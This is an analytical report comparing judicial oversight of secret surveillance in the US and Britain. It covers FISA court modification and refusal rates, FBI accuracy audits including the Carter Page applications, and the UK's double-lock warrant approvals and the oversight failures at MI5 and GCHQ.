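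Either the judges became stricter or the applications became worse, and the totals don't show which. The share of applications changed or refused never fell back to its 2016 level, and the court refused more applications in full in 2018 than in 2017. If the judges had only become stricter, the government should have responded by filing fewer weak applications, and the share should then have fallen. Filings dropped by 42% between 2016 and 2019, but the share was slightly higher in 2019 than in 2017. One possible reason is that the government loses little when a draft fails. Its lawyers can submit a doubtful request, learn what the judge objects to, and fix it within days, so they have less reason to screen requests strictly beforehand.

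The largest change in the table is the number of applications, which fell by 83% between 2016 and 2025. The steepest yearly drop came in 2020, when the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2021) recorded 489 surveillance and search applications, down from 863 the year before. The pandemic began that year, and an inspector general's report had already found serious errors in the FBI's applications, so the court's strictness is only one of several possible causes. Fewer applications also do not necessarily mean less surveillance. emptywheel's *The FISA Court Rejected Far More Applications Last Year* (2018) pointed out that the government sometimes takes its wiretapping elsewhere when the court rejects a practice.

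### The 21 refusals before 2017

The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court refused a record number of applications in 2017, 26 in full and 50 in part. These totals include business records and other categories that the table leaves out. The newspaper compared them with only 21 rejections in the court's roughly forty years before Trump took office.

That comparison mixes the two ways of counting. Until mid-2015, the regular public statistics covered only the outcomes of applications that the government had formally filed. In a typical report covering 1998, Attorney General Janet Reno wrote that the court had issued orders on all 796 applications and had neither modified nor denied any of the requested authority (Reno, 1999). Her letter did not count drafts that the government had changed or abandoned. Such reports also left out requests that the Justice Department's lawyers never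 sent to the court, such as the one to monitor Wen Ho Lee in 1997.

The total of 21 also leaves out some refusals that the administrative office had already reported. The court formally refused eleven applications up to 2012. The office recorded five more full refusals for the last seven months of 2015 and nine for 2016, bringing the total to 25. *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (emptywheel, 2018) disputes the claim that 2017 set a record. Comparable figures go back only to June 2015, so 2017 was the highest in just two and a half years of data. The court then refused more applications in full in 2018 than in 2017.

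The older statistics record a few open disagreements. In 2002 the court approved two applications only after modifying them to limit how closely intelligence officers could work with criminal prosecutors. The government treated this as a partial refusal and appealed, and the Court of Review reversed the modifications, according to the notes to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, a table from an American privacy group. Nobody represented the targets in the appeal.

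Judge Walton's 2013 letter is the best evidence that judges were changing applications long before 2017. He put the share changed at 24.4% over three months, while the official figure for the year was 2%. His figure is not directly comparable with those in the table because he also counted changes to the information behind the orders. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts only changes to the orders themselves, as it noted in its report for 2015.

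Walton's definition was broader than the office's, yet it produced a lower share for 2013 than the office's did for 2017. The court therefore probably did change more orders in 2017 than in 2013, but the increase was far smaller than the newspaper's comparison implied. The jump from 2% in 2013 to 19% in 2015 was largely due to a change in what officials counted.

### What a modification consists of

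The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts only "substantive" modifications, and its report for 2024 gives four examples. A judge may require the government to report back to the court, or alter a reporting duty that the government proposed. A judge may change how the order describes the targeted person, the line or account to be monitored, or the property to be searched. A judge may also set tighter limits on what the FBI can keep and share about other people, or make the order last for a shorter time than the government wanted. Removing a target or a telephone line altogether counts as a partial refusal. The office began listing partial refusals separately in its report for 2016. The year before, it had included them among the modifications.

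These changes differ greatly in importance. Cutting an order from 90 days to 30 removes two thirds of the surveillance time. Correcting the description of an email account might change nothing in practice, or it might stop the FBI from reading a stranger's messages. Requiring an extra report to the court does not change the surveillance, though it may help the judge decide whether to renew it. The office combines all of these in one published number, in which an order with one small change counts the same as an order with five large ones. Readers cannot find out how many orders the judges shortened, or by how much.

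Refusals are easier to interpret, because they always give the government less than it asked for. In 2025 the court refused 18 of 257 applications (7%) in whole or in part, and the share has stayed between 4% and 7% since 2017. The court reduced the government's powers at least this often, since shorter orders and tighter handling rules also reduce them. The partial refusals may still be small. The department reported that between 500 and 999 people were targets of electronic surveillance orders in 2025, so the average application covered at least two people, and a judge could remove one of them and leave most of the surveillance in place.

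The office's reports offer some evidence that many modifications concern how the government will carry out the surveillance. When the government wants to target an American who is abroad, FISA has the judge decide whether the person is probably outside the country and probably an agent of a foreign power, but bars the judge from reviewing the means of surveillance. Between 2016 and 2024 the court changed or refused 30 of 470 such applications, or 6%, compared with 28% of the surveillance and search applications in the table and 24% of those for business records. The rate may be lower because judges cannot review the means of surveillance in these cases, although applications about Americans abroad may also simply be stronger.

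James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021 and became its presiding judge, said at a conference in March 2026 that the government has to modify about 20% of applications before the court approves them (Swift 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). He also described the judges' questions. A judge might ask how the FBI knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer, or how it knows that a suspicious contact was not innocent. These questions test probable cause, and a bad answer could end the application. If the answer is good, the order stays the same and the administrative office counts no modification, so the official figures miss some of the scrutiny that Boasberg described. They also don't show whether the FBI's answers were true, which requires a later check against its files.

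Boasberg added that he writes no opinion when he approves an ordinary application, so outsiders cannot read the judges' reasons to learn which changes mattered.

The department and the administrative office also describe the cause of the changes differently. The department told Congress that the government may modify or withdraw an application between draft and final version "for a variety of reasons", including but not limited to the court's concerns. If the 39% includes changes that the government would have made anyway, it overstates the court's effect. Under its stated rules, the administrative office excludes such changes, because it counts an alteration to a draft order only if it "resulted from the Court's assessment", and an abandoned draft only if the court had advised that it would not grant the application as proposed.

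But someone has to decide in each case what caused the change, and the government's lawyers may already have had second thoughts before the court's staff called. The figures also come from the court, whose judges have spent more than a decade answering the charge that they are a rubber stamp. The 39% is therefore better read as a generous estimate of how often the judges changed or refused what the government asked for. It underestimates how often they made the government do something, because it leaves out every case in which the FBI had to find more evidence.

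### The January 2025 refusal

The court has explained very few of its refusals in public. In January 2025 it refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique, and in July the government published a redacted version of the opinion. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, summarised the ruling in a press release (ODNI, 2025).

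The FBI's application failed the part of FISA's probable cause test that covers the lines or accounts to be monitored. The statute requires probable cause for "each of" these "facilities or places", so the FBI could not monitor ten telephones based on evidence that the suspect uses one of them. The details of the targets and the technology are redacted, so the public still cannot tell whether the FBI's technique raised this kind of problem.

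The court appointed an outside lawyer to address the legal question before it ruled in 2025. It had done the same in an earlier case about the meaning of "facilities". Judge Rosemary Collyer granted that application in March 2020 on a new interpretation of the word, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court has thus been willing to reinterpret the requirement, but the 2025 ruling shows that the government can still fail to meet it.

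The department's figures for 2025 do not show this refusal. The department reported that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance filed that year, so the FBI must have filed this one earlier or never filed it in final form. It was probably the surveillance application that the administrative office listed as pending at the end of 2024, since a new legal question would explain the delay. The department said that the court had decided one application left over from 2024, but did not report the outcome.

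A refusal like this can matter more than dozens of modified orders. The FBI loses only one telephone line if a judge removes that line from an application, but if a judge finds that a technique does not meet the statute, the FBI has reason to drop every other request that would use the technique, unless it finds a better argument or wins on appeal. Those dropped requests would not appear in either count.

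## How accurate were the applications the US court approved?

Auditors checked 29 FISC-approved applications against the FBI's records. The Justice Department eventually reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of the 29 applications. The judges could hardly have found these errors, because they saw the applications but not the records behind them.

A FISC judge can question the government about what an application contains, but doesn't have the case file, with its interview notes, informants' reports and messages from other agencies. In an ordinary criminal case, a defence lawyer may later challenge the statement police used to get a wiretap, but targets of FISA surveillance almost never get that chance. The court therefore depends on the government's duty of candour and on the FBI's internal checks.

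### The Woods procedures

The FBI's main check on accuracy is a set of rules called the Woods procedures, after the FBI lawyer who drafted them. The FBI adopted them in April 2001, after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 counterterrorism applications. The agent on the case must keep a "Woods file" with a document supporting every factual claim in the application. If the application mentions a suspect's trip, for example, the file should contain something like a plane ticket or a car rental record (WABE, *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications*). The agent's supervisor must check the file against the application, and both must sign a form. When the FBI asks to renew an order, the agent must verify the old claims again as well as the new ones.

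Until 2021, the person who swore to the application was usually a manager at FBI headquarters. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that this manager typically had no detailed knowledge of the case and relied on the signed form. The auditors generally found no evidence, apart from the signatures, that supervisors had checked anything.

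Even an agent who follows the procedures perfectly can mislead a judge. The procedures cover only the claims in an application, so the agent can leave out a fact that undermines the case. If a claim comes from an informant, the agent has to document only that the informant said it, not that it is true. To make up for this, the application is supposed to tell the judge how reliable the informant is, in words that the informant's FBI handler has approved.

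### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI applied to monitor Carter Page, a former foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, on suspicion that he was an agent of Russia. The court approved that application and three renewals, which together allowed about eleven months of surveillance. A different judge considered each one. DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), which drew on more than a million documents and interviews with over 100 witnesses, identified 17 significant errors and omissions. The first application contained seven, which the FBI repeated in every renewal, and the renewals added ten more.

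The prospect of review held the FBI back at first. In August 2016, government lawyers decided that the evidence against Page fell short of probable cause. The investigators revived the request on 19 September, the day they received reports by Christopher Steele. Steele was a former British intelligence officer whom a Washington research firm had hired to investigate Trump's ties to Russia. The lawyers had wanted more evidence, and they received allegations about Page that the FBI had not corroborated.

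Under the Woods procedures, the FBI could use those allegations if it quoted them correctly and described Steele's record accurately. The FBI stated in its application that his earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The investigators had not checked this with Steele's handler, who told the Inspector General that most of the reporting was uncorroborated and none of it had been used in a criminal case.

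Most of the 17 problems were omissions. Page had told another US agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, and that agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. The FBI cited his contacts with one of those officers as evidence against him without mentioning that he had reported them. The Justice Department lawyer drafting the application had asked about Page's relationship with the other agency. The case agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the agency had told the FBI otherwise the month before.

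The question of whether the surveillance target had been a source for the other agency came up again in June 2017, when the FBI official who had to swear to the last renewal wanted a definite answer. An FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into an email from that agency and sent it to the official, who then signed. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received probation.

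By then the FBI had also interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted key allegations in the reports. The last two renewals stated only that the FBI had met this person to corroborate Steele's reporting and had found the source "truthful and cooperative". A judge would naturally have read that as confirmation. In July 2018 the Justice Department cited the interview to the court in defence of the applications. The FBI had not told the department's lawyers about the contradictions, and the department later learned of them from the Inspector General.

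DOJ OIG found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias influenced the decision to seek surveillance. It also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The government never charged Page, so no defence lawyer could contest the applications in a criminal trial.

More careful reading by the judges would probably not have changed the outcome. Senior officials had already given the first application more scrutiny than usual, and it made the case look stronger than it was. A reviewer who hears only from the applicant can decide whether the stated facts would be sufficient if they were true and complete, but someone has to compare the application with the file to find out whether they are. Questions can help. Stuart Evans, a senior Justice Department lawyer, kept asking about Steele's possible bias, so the department's lawyers used information from the FBI to write a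 footnote about the likely political purpose of Steele's research. But the FBI gave a wrong answer to an equally good question about Page's work with the other agency.

### A wider sample

The Page case was unusually sensitive, so the Inspector General next examined more typical applications. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz 2020) reported the first results. His staff visited eight FBI field offices and selected 29 of the more than 700 applications those offices had submitted about Americans over five years. They then tried to trace every factual claim to a document in the Woods file. The FBI could not find the original files for four of the applications, and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The other 25 applications all had problems, with an average of about 20 each and a maximum of about 65. The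 auditors chose the sample by judgement, not at random, so these rates cannot be generalised to all FISA applications.

The figure of 20 also overstates how often the FBI got something wrong, since many of the claims were correct but lacked the right document in the Woods file. After the FBI and the Justice Department searched their other records, the final count for the 29 applications was 209 errors, about seven per application, plus another 209 claims whose support was outside the Woods file. The FBI estimated that the first 14 applications it rechecked contained about 2,651 factual claims, and it flagged 64 of them, or 2.4%, as errors. With almost 190 claims in an average application, even an agent who gets nearly everything right will usually make a few mistakes.

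The FBI and the Justice Department could have discovered the pattern years earlier. Their lawyers had reviewed 42 applications from the same eight offices and found about 390 problems in 39 of them, even though they told the offices in advance which applications they would check. FBI headquarters tracked whether its field lawyers had done their reviews but did not analyse the results. Those lawyers had to tell the department only about errors that the FBI considered potentially material, meaning relevant to probable cause. The FBI therefore decided which of its own errors to report to the department and, through it, to the court.

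After Horowitz's memorandum, the FBI's field offices reported on the Woods files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. DOJ OIG found that at least 183 files, or about 2.6%, were missing or incomplete, compared with four out of 29 in the sample. If the true rate were 2.6%, a random sample of 29 would include four such files less than 1% of the time. However, the sample was not random, and the auditors regarded 183 as a minimum because the offices had reported their results in hundreds of documents with no common format.

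In November 2020, in response to an order about accuracy, the government told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of its Woods files. A file counted as "accounted for" even if a field office had only just rebuilt it. The government left out the number the court most needed, which was how many offices had done this.

### How serious were the errors?

The FBI accepted the Inspector General's recommendations but played down the errors. In July 2020 it announced that the review had found "only two material errors" in the 29 applications, and that neither had affected probable cause. The head of the Justice Department's National Security Division said he was pleased with the result. In October the government reported two more material errors, bringing the total to four out of 209 errors.

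The department classified the other 205 as follows, according to DOJ OIG:

| Error judged not material | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the source document | 93 | The target was returning from the country of concern, according to the application, but from another continent, according to the file |
| Wrong date | 42 | November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
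| No support found anywhere | 17 | The application credited a relative of the target as the origin of some information, but the file did not show this |
| Wrong source named | 15 | The application credited social media for information that came from an informant |

In its statement, the FBI gave misspelled words and slightly wrong dates as examples. Dates and typing errors make up only 80 of the 205 errors, or 39%. Some of the others look important, at least when read without the rest of the application. If the FBI suspects that someone is working for a foreign government, it matters whether that person has just been to that country.

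The four errors the department considered material were more clearly material. One application included a target's expressed support for an organisation but omitted evidence that the remarks were meant to provoke the police. Another described a target as supporting a group when the file showed support for a cause. A third gave a date for evidence that a target was using a financial account, but some of that evidence was several years older. The fourth error was a missing statement about an informant's reliability.

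These errors were 2% of the total, but they affected three of the 29 applications. The share of applications affected is more useful for judging the court's work, because a judge approves whole applications. In this sample, 93% of the approved applications contained at least one error, about 10% contained a material error, and none contained an error that would have changed the court's decision.

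The figure of zero is the department's own assessment, and its lawyers had an interest in concluding that the orders were valid because they had filed the applications. But the department sometimes overruled the FBI. It reported to the court 30 errors that field staff had denied, and it judged one omission material after a field office had dismissed it as "subjective". The court also received the list of errors and could question how the department had classified them.

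The department is probably right that none of the 209 known errors would have changed a decision. Probable cause is a fairly low standard, and one wrong fact among 190 will seldom be decisive. But the department said little in its reply about omissions, the main problem in the Page case. The auditors did not look for evidence that agents had left out. In its later review, the FBI checked whether the statements in each application had support, so it could find a missing fact only if checking a statement happened to reveal it. The number of serious omissions in the 29 applications is therefore unknown.

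In the Page case, the department conceded that the errors mattered. It concluded that at least the last two of the four orders had insufficient grounds for probable cause. All four were counted as approvals in the official statistics.

### How the court and Congress responded

Judges began to act after the Inspector General published his findings. On 17 December 2019 the court ordered the government to explain how it would make future applications accurate and complete. The FBI proposed twelve changes. The court then appointed David Kris, an outside lawyer who had once headed the National Security Division, to evaluate them, and he concluded that they were not enough. On his recommendation, the government agreed that field agents who knew the case would swear to the facts instead of managers at headquarters. It also agreed that FBI leaders would speak consistently about the need to follow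 the rules.

In March 2020 Judge Boasberg, by then the court's presiding judge, barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review for their FISA work from helping to prepare applications until those reviews ended. The Washington Times (2020) reported that, after Horowitz's memorandum, he demanded the names of the targets in the 29 cases and wrote that the findings gave the court less reason to trust the FBI. He also ordered the government to assess whether any material errors made the surveillance orders invalid. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Granting Extension of Time* (2020) later gave the government more time to answer. The court was now asking for the right information, but it still relied on the government to search the files and judge its own errors.

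The FBI made further changes in July 2021. Supervisors must now check every claim against the document that supports it, including in renewals. They must also attest that the department's lawyers have received any information that might reasonably cast doubt on the application. The department stopped telling field offices in advance which applications it would review. The most direct response to the Page case was the department's "completeness reviews", begun in May 2020, which search for material facts that agents left out.

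Under the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), the judge who approved surveillance of an American must also hear any request to extend it, where practicable. The law also requires a sworn statement of an application's factual claims, according to a summary by the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. The court must appoint a lawyer to review applications about Americans, identify weaknesses in the evidence and recommend whether to approve them.

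A judge who sees every renewal can ask what months of surveillance have produced, which was harder when four judges each saw one Page application. The reviewing lawyer's job is to look for problems in the applications on the court's behalf. But neither the judge nor the lawyer could have learned from the applications that Steele's source had contradicted him. The lawyer would need access to the FBI's file to find that out.

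### Have error rates fallen?

The Inspector General does not appear to have repeated the 29-application study, and no later public figures show whether the FBI's applications have become more accurate. His office's most recent major report on FISA, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ OIG, 2025), instead examined the FBI's searches of messages that the government had already collected under Section 702, a part of FISA for targeting foreigners abroad. The number of searches that broke the rules had fallen substantially, and most remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The report covered only one year under the 2024 law, and the Inspector General declined to conclude that the improvement would last.

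Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, is more sceptical. She told The American Prospect in 2026 that the official figures leave out searches the FBI makes with certain filtering tools. Even if the improvement is real, it may not extend to applications, because the department reviews only a sample of them for accuracy, whereas the 2024 law required it to audit every search about an American.

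Auditing every application would now be feasible. In the six months to February 2021, the department reviewed 30 applications for accuracy and 42 for completeness. The court received 257 surveillance and search applications in 2025, so checking all of them for both would take roughly three to four times as much work a year as the department was doing then.

The FBI has weakened one of its internal checks. In 2020 the Attorney General authorised a new Office of Internal Auditing, whose duties were to include checking that applications were accurate and complete. It consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In May 2025, The Independent's *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance* relayed a New York Times report that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had closed the office. In October, the Justice Department's inspector general described the change as a merger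 into the FBI's Inspection Division that still needed the department's approval, and said the office's head had resigned in April. A bill now before Congress, S. 4082, includes a section on strengthening accuracy procedures, but it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends.

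## What does a judge's second approval change in Britain?

In Britain a judge reviews the most intrusive kinds of surveillance after a minister or police chief has approved them. In 2024 the judges considered 7,215 requests and refused 13, about one in 550, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Staff at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which supports the judges and inspects the agencies, also decide most requests for phone and internet records, and they sent back about one in eleven for more work.

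### How the double lock works

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created this arrangement, known as the double lock, which came into force in 2018. Suppose MI5, the domestic security service, wants to read a suspect's messages. Its officers write an application explaining why this is necessary and proportionate, and the Home Secretary decides whether to issue a warrant. The warrant normally cannot take effect until a Judicial Commissioner approves the decision. Judicial Commissioners are serving or retired senior judges who work part-time under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson. If a police force wants to hack a phone, its chief constable decides instead of the Home Secretary, subject to the same approval.

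The Act requires the judge, called a commissioner, to review the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality rather than decide afresh, using the principles that courts apply in judicial review. When Parliament debated the bill, critics feared that this meant a very weak test, since British courts traditionally overturn an official's judgement only if no reasonable official could have reached it. Parliament responded by requiring commissioners to take enough care to meet the Act's privacy duties. In 2018 the Commissioner's office rejected the weak test in published guidance and said its judges would examine necessity and proportionality as courts do in human rights cases. The judges still start from the facts that the applicant supplies, and nobody represents the target.

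The Act requires a commissioner to give written reasons for refusing to approve a warrant, but not for approving one. After a refusal, the minister or police chief can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide, unless that Commissioner made the refusal.

In an urgent case, a warrant can take effect before a judge approves it, but a judge must review it within three working days. If the judge refuses approval, the warrant ends, there is no appeal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and the judge can order the agency to destroy what it collected. IPCO counted 264 urgent warrants for interception and 565 for hacking in 2024, so 14% of all warrants for those two powers were issued without a judge's prior approval.

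### Thirteen refusals

| Power, 2024 | Considered | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a target's communications | 3,059 | 3,058 | 1 |
| Hacking a target's devices | 3,036 | 3,028 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 515 | 0 |
| Examining a particular person's data in material collected in bulk | 209 | 209 | 0 |
| Bulk interception, hacking and communications data | 80 | 80 | 0 |
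| Bulk personal datasets, which mostly concern people of no interest | 159 | 158 | 1 |
| Using communications data to identify a journalist's source | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 141 | 3 |
| **Total** | **7,215** | **7,202** | **13** |

The commissioners also approved 102 renewals of long undercover deployments that year. They have not refused a renewal of this kind since at least 2020.

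Eight of the nine refusals for interception and hacking were for hacking, although the two powers had almost the same number of applications. If refusals were equally likely for both, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time. This may be because ministers, helped by their department's officials, decide every interception application, whereas police chiefs decide many of the hacking applications. A weak request may be more likely to get past a police chief and reach the judge. IPCO does not break down the refusals by applicant, so this is a guess.

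Requests to keep legally privileged material, such as a suspect's conversations with a lawyer, are refused more often. Commissioners refused 19 of 872 between 2018 and 2024, or 2.2%, compared with 0.14% for everything else in the table for 2024. The commissioner makes the decision on these requests, rather than reviewing a minister's. But privileged material is also unusually sensitive and strongly protected by the courts, so the higher refusal rate may have little to do with who decides first.

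### What the refusals leave out

The 13 refusals understate the judges' influence because they leave out applications that were revised and then approved. In 93 cases in 2024, a commissioner asked the applicant for clarification before deciding. IPCO reports that in most of these cases the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application, and the commissioner approved it. IPCO does not say how many applicants narrowed their plans and how many only explained them better. Even if all 93 requests for clarification had led to real changes, the judges would have changed or refused at most 1.5% of applications. The American court changed or refused 39% of surveillance and search applications in 2025.

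These two percentages measure different things. The American figure includes changes to drafts. In Britain, much of the redrafting happens before the minister signs, and nobody publishes how many requests ministers refuse or officials send back. The British table also has no column for conditions or withdrawals, and the 93 cases exclude questions the judges asked IPCO's own lawyers, inspectors and technology experts.

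Some of IPCO's influence comes before any application is submitted. In 2024 the intelligence agencies asked IPCO to look at draft applications under new rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. IPCO objected to how the agencies had defined the categories of data. If the agencies then rewrote the drafts, the later statistics would show only approvals.

A dispute with MI5 shows how the judges can change a whole class of requests without refusing any. An agreement with the United States lets British agencies obtain data directly from American technology companies. Some companies hold only contact lists, while others may hand over years of stored messages. The Commissioner's office told MI5 it was giving too little thought to how intrusive each request would be. MI5 replied that the judges had to consider only whether targeting the person was justified, not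 the particular email address or account. The office disagreed, but rather than keep arguing, it used its statutory power to demand information. Every agency must now state how far back its request for stored data goes, so that a judge can weigh this before targeting begins. Commissioners carried out 3,265 reviews of targeting decisions under the agreement in 2024.

The judges have limited time. In October 2024 the Commissioner cut their number from 15 to 13 and each judge's yearly commitment from 90 days to 80, which reduced the total from 1,350 working days to 1,040. At 2024's volume, the decisions in the table and the reviews under the American agreement would average about ten per working day, and the judges also help with inspections. IPCO maintains that the cut did not reduce its service for authorisations. The government also reduced IPCO's budget for the following year by about 4%.

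### Phone and internet records

Communications data shows who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not the content of the message. British authorities request it far more often than warrants, mostly to investigate crime. Parliament first tried having ordinary magistrates review local councils' requests. From November 2012, a council in England or Wales needed a magistrate's approval to obtain communications data, watch someone covertly or use an informant.

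In 2014 the Office of Surveillance Commissioners, which then inspected covert surveillance, reported that magistrates and their staff varied widely in how well they understood the law. It had heard of one magistrate who approved surveillance retrospectively, and of another who signed a form that the council had mistakenly filled in with the details of a different case. These anecdotes don't establish an error rate, but the second strongly suggests that the magistrate hadn't read the form. A magistrate might see such a request only once in several years. David Anderson, a barrister who was then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, recommended in 2015 that Parliament end the requirement for magistrates to approve requests for communications data.

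Parliament kept magistrates' approval of councils' requests for communications data in the 2016 Act but replaced it two years later, mainly because of a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2016 the court held that authorities generally need approval from a court or independent body before they obtain retained communications data. Police forces had been approving their own requests, so Britain needed an independent reviewer for hundreds of thousands of cases a year. The government created a central office with trained, full-time staff, which began work in 2019 and merged with IPCO in March 2024. Councils now apply to this office too. Magistrates still approve English and Welsh councils' use of covert surveillance and informants, but councils seldom use these powers. Across the country, they authorised covert surveillance 206 times and informants seven times in 2024.

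IPCO publishes much fuller statistics for communications data than for warrants:

| Year | Applications | Authorised | Returned for rework | Rejected | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 226,383 | 199,482 | 23,596 | 244 | 3,051 |
| 2021 | 245,272 | 222,009 | 20,244 | 282 | 2,736 |
| 2022 | 270,842 | 245,125 | 21,529 | 100 | 4,087 |
| 2023 | 301,957 | 273,099 | 22,688 | 117 | 6,053 |
| 2024 | 329,098 | 291,345 | 29,129 | 65 | 8,558 |

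In 2024, 11.5% of applications were returned, rejected or withdrawn, almost the same share as in 2020. The office rejected one application in 5,000, a smaller share than in 2020, so rejections alone would make it look more lenient. Applications rose again in 2025, to 349,097, and the office authorised 316,961 of them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

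Staff may return an application only because it lacks a date. They recorded 46,185 reasons for the 29,129 returns in 2024, since one application can have several faults. About 35% of the reasons concerned the need for the data, proportionality, or intrusion on bystanders, which are the questions that justify having a reviewer. Most of the others concerned matters such as dates, accuracy and whether the applicant had ticked the right box. The figures do not show how many returned applications later succeeded or whether they then asked for less data.

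Returns for failing to show necessity nearly doubled in a year, from 4,471 to 8,320. IPCO presents its returns as evidence of close scrutiny, and attributes changes in their number partly to more complex applications and a wider definition of communications data. It also changed its computer system in 2024 to record the reasons for returns in more detail, so better recording may explain some of the increase.

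Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the office's most urgent category, which it aims to decide within six working hours, to get faster decisions. This delayed routine cases. The category's share of applications more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25%, then fell to 18% by November after the office raised the matter with police leaders.

Agencies can also avoid the reviewer altogether by asking companies to hand over data voluntarily, as MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had been doing. Under the official code of practice, authorities were not to invite telecommunications operators to disclose communications data this way. The agencies argued that their arrangements complied, partly because the public could learn about such disclosures from legislation. Leveson called that "wholly unrealistic" and ruled that both agencies had made an error under the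 Act. But he accepted that they could not follow the rule strictly, because so many companies count as operators and an agency often cannot know in advance what kind of data they hold. The government then removed the rule from the code, with effect from June 2025, and the agencies kept the practice.

### What inspectors find after approval

In 2024 the three intelligence agencies reported 333 errors, up from 222 the year before. MI5 accounted for 203 of them, and 113 of those concerned bulk personal datasets. Most of the dataset errors were typing mistakes, discovered because MI5 had begun to audit more closely the reasons its staff gave for examining the data. Police and other authorities reported 1,730 errors in obtaining communications data, equal to 0.5% of authorisations. Telecommunications companies caused 360 of these.

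IPCO classed none of the year's errors as serious. An error is serious if it causes someone significant harm or prejudice and the public interest requires IPCO to tell that person about it. In 2025 IPCO found four serious errors, EconoTimes reported. These statistics mainly count occasions when an authority broke the rules while using a power, and authorities report most of them themselves. They are therefore no substitute for an audit like the American one, which compared applications with the FBI's files.

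An approval can also rest on intelligence that nobody yet knows to be wrong. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes a failure disclosed in the Commissioner's report for 2025. A method GCHQ used to find new suspects did not work for one unusual internet application. Innocent people came under suspicion of terrorism, and officers detained five of them at ports or airports and copied their devices. The Commissioner's office concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. A judge reading a warrant application could not have foreseen it either.

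GCHQ's lost storage devices, the subject of Martin's headline, raise a different problem. Judges who approve a warrant assume that the agency will look after what it collects, and MI5 had already shown that this assumption could be unsafe. Inspectors had asked both agencies to check their devices in 2023. GCHQ cannot account for thousands of memory sticks, discs and drives, some of which may hold data obtained under the Act. It described this as a record-keeping problem and told Martin that it had acted on all the recommendations.

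### MI5's assurances

Before issuing an interception warrant, the Home Secretary must be satisfied that MI5 has arrangements to limit who can see and copy the material, and to destroy it when there is no longer a reason to keep it. MI5 assured ministers, and later the Judicial Commissioners, that these arrangements were in place. But by 2016 its own staff had warned that data might be held in parts of a major computer system that nobody properly controlled. By early 2018 senior managers knew of a high risk that the system still held material MI5 should have deleted.

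MI5 kept applying for warrants and did not tell the Commissioner, then Sir Adrian Fulford, about the problems with its handling of data until late February 2019. He sent in inspectors in March. On 5 April he concluded that MI5 had undoubtedly held and handled data unlawfully, and that what it had told his judges could not be reconciled with what it had known for a long time. He said he was, in effect, placing its handling of the data in "special measures". The judges continued to approve warrants because MI5 had started to repair the system, but they demanded more evidence than usual that the repairs were being made.

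The details became public through a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled on a further claim by Liberty and another campaign group, Privacy International. It found serious failings at MI5 from late 2014 to April 2019. It also found that Home Secretaries had acted unlawfully in issuing warrants from December 2016, because they had received signs of the problem but not made adequate enquiries. The tribunal did not quash the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data.

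From 2018 until early 2019, ministers and judges failed in the same way, by approving warrants on the strength of MI5's assurances. A second reader of a misleading document adds little protection if neither reader can see the system it describes. Home Secretaries kept signing warrants for more than two years after the first signs of trouble reached their department, whereas the Commissioner investigated and imposed new demands in about six weeks. The comparison is slightly unfair to ministers, because MI5 told the Commissioner plainly about a problem it had only hinted at to them. But MI5 also needed his judges' approval for every renewal, which gave him leverage that an inspector without a veto would have lacked.

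A second case concerned MI5's evidence in court, not its warrants. A woman sued over her treatment by a former partner, a neo-Nazi MI5 informant known as Agent X, whom she accused of abuse. MI5 told the courts under oath that it had never revealed his role. In fact, an MI5 officer had disclosed it to a BBC journalist who was investigating Agent X (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). The High Court gave judgment on the false evidence in July 2025, and Leveson's office took on an independent investigation. In a progress letter to the Attorney General, *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court*, Leveson (2025) agreed with the High Court and the tribunal that the investigation had to move quickly.

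His deputy, Sir John Goldring, led the investigation. The Prime Minister, the Home Secretary and both courts received a secret version of the report on 6 July 2026, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). The Commissioner published an open version ten days later. The investigation found that MI5 had misled the courts about its ties to the informant, Lawless reported. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5.

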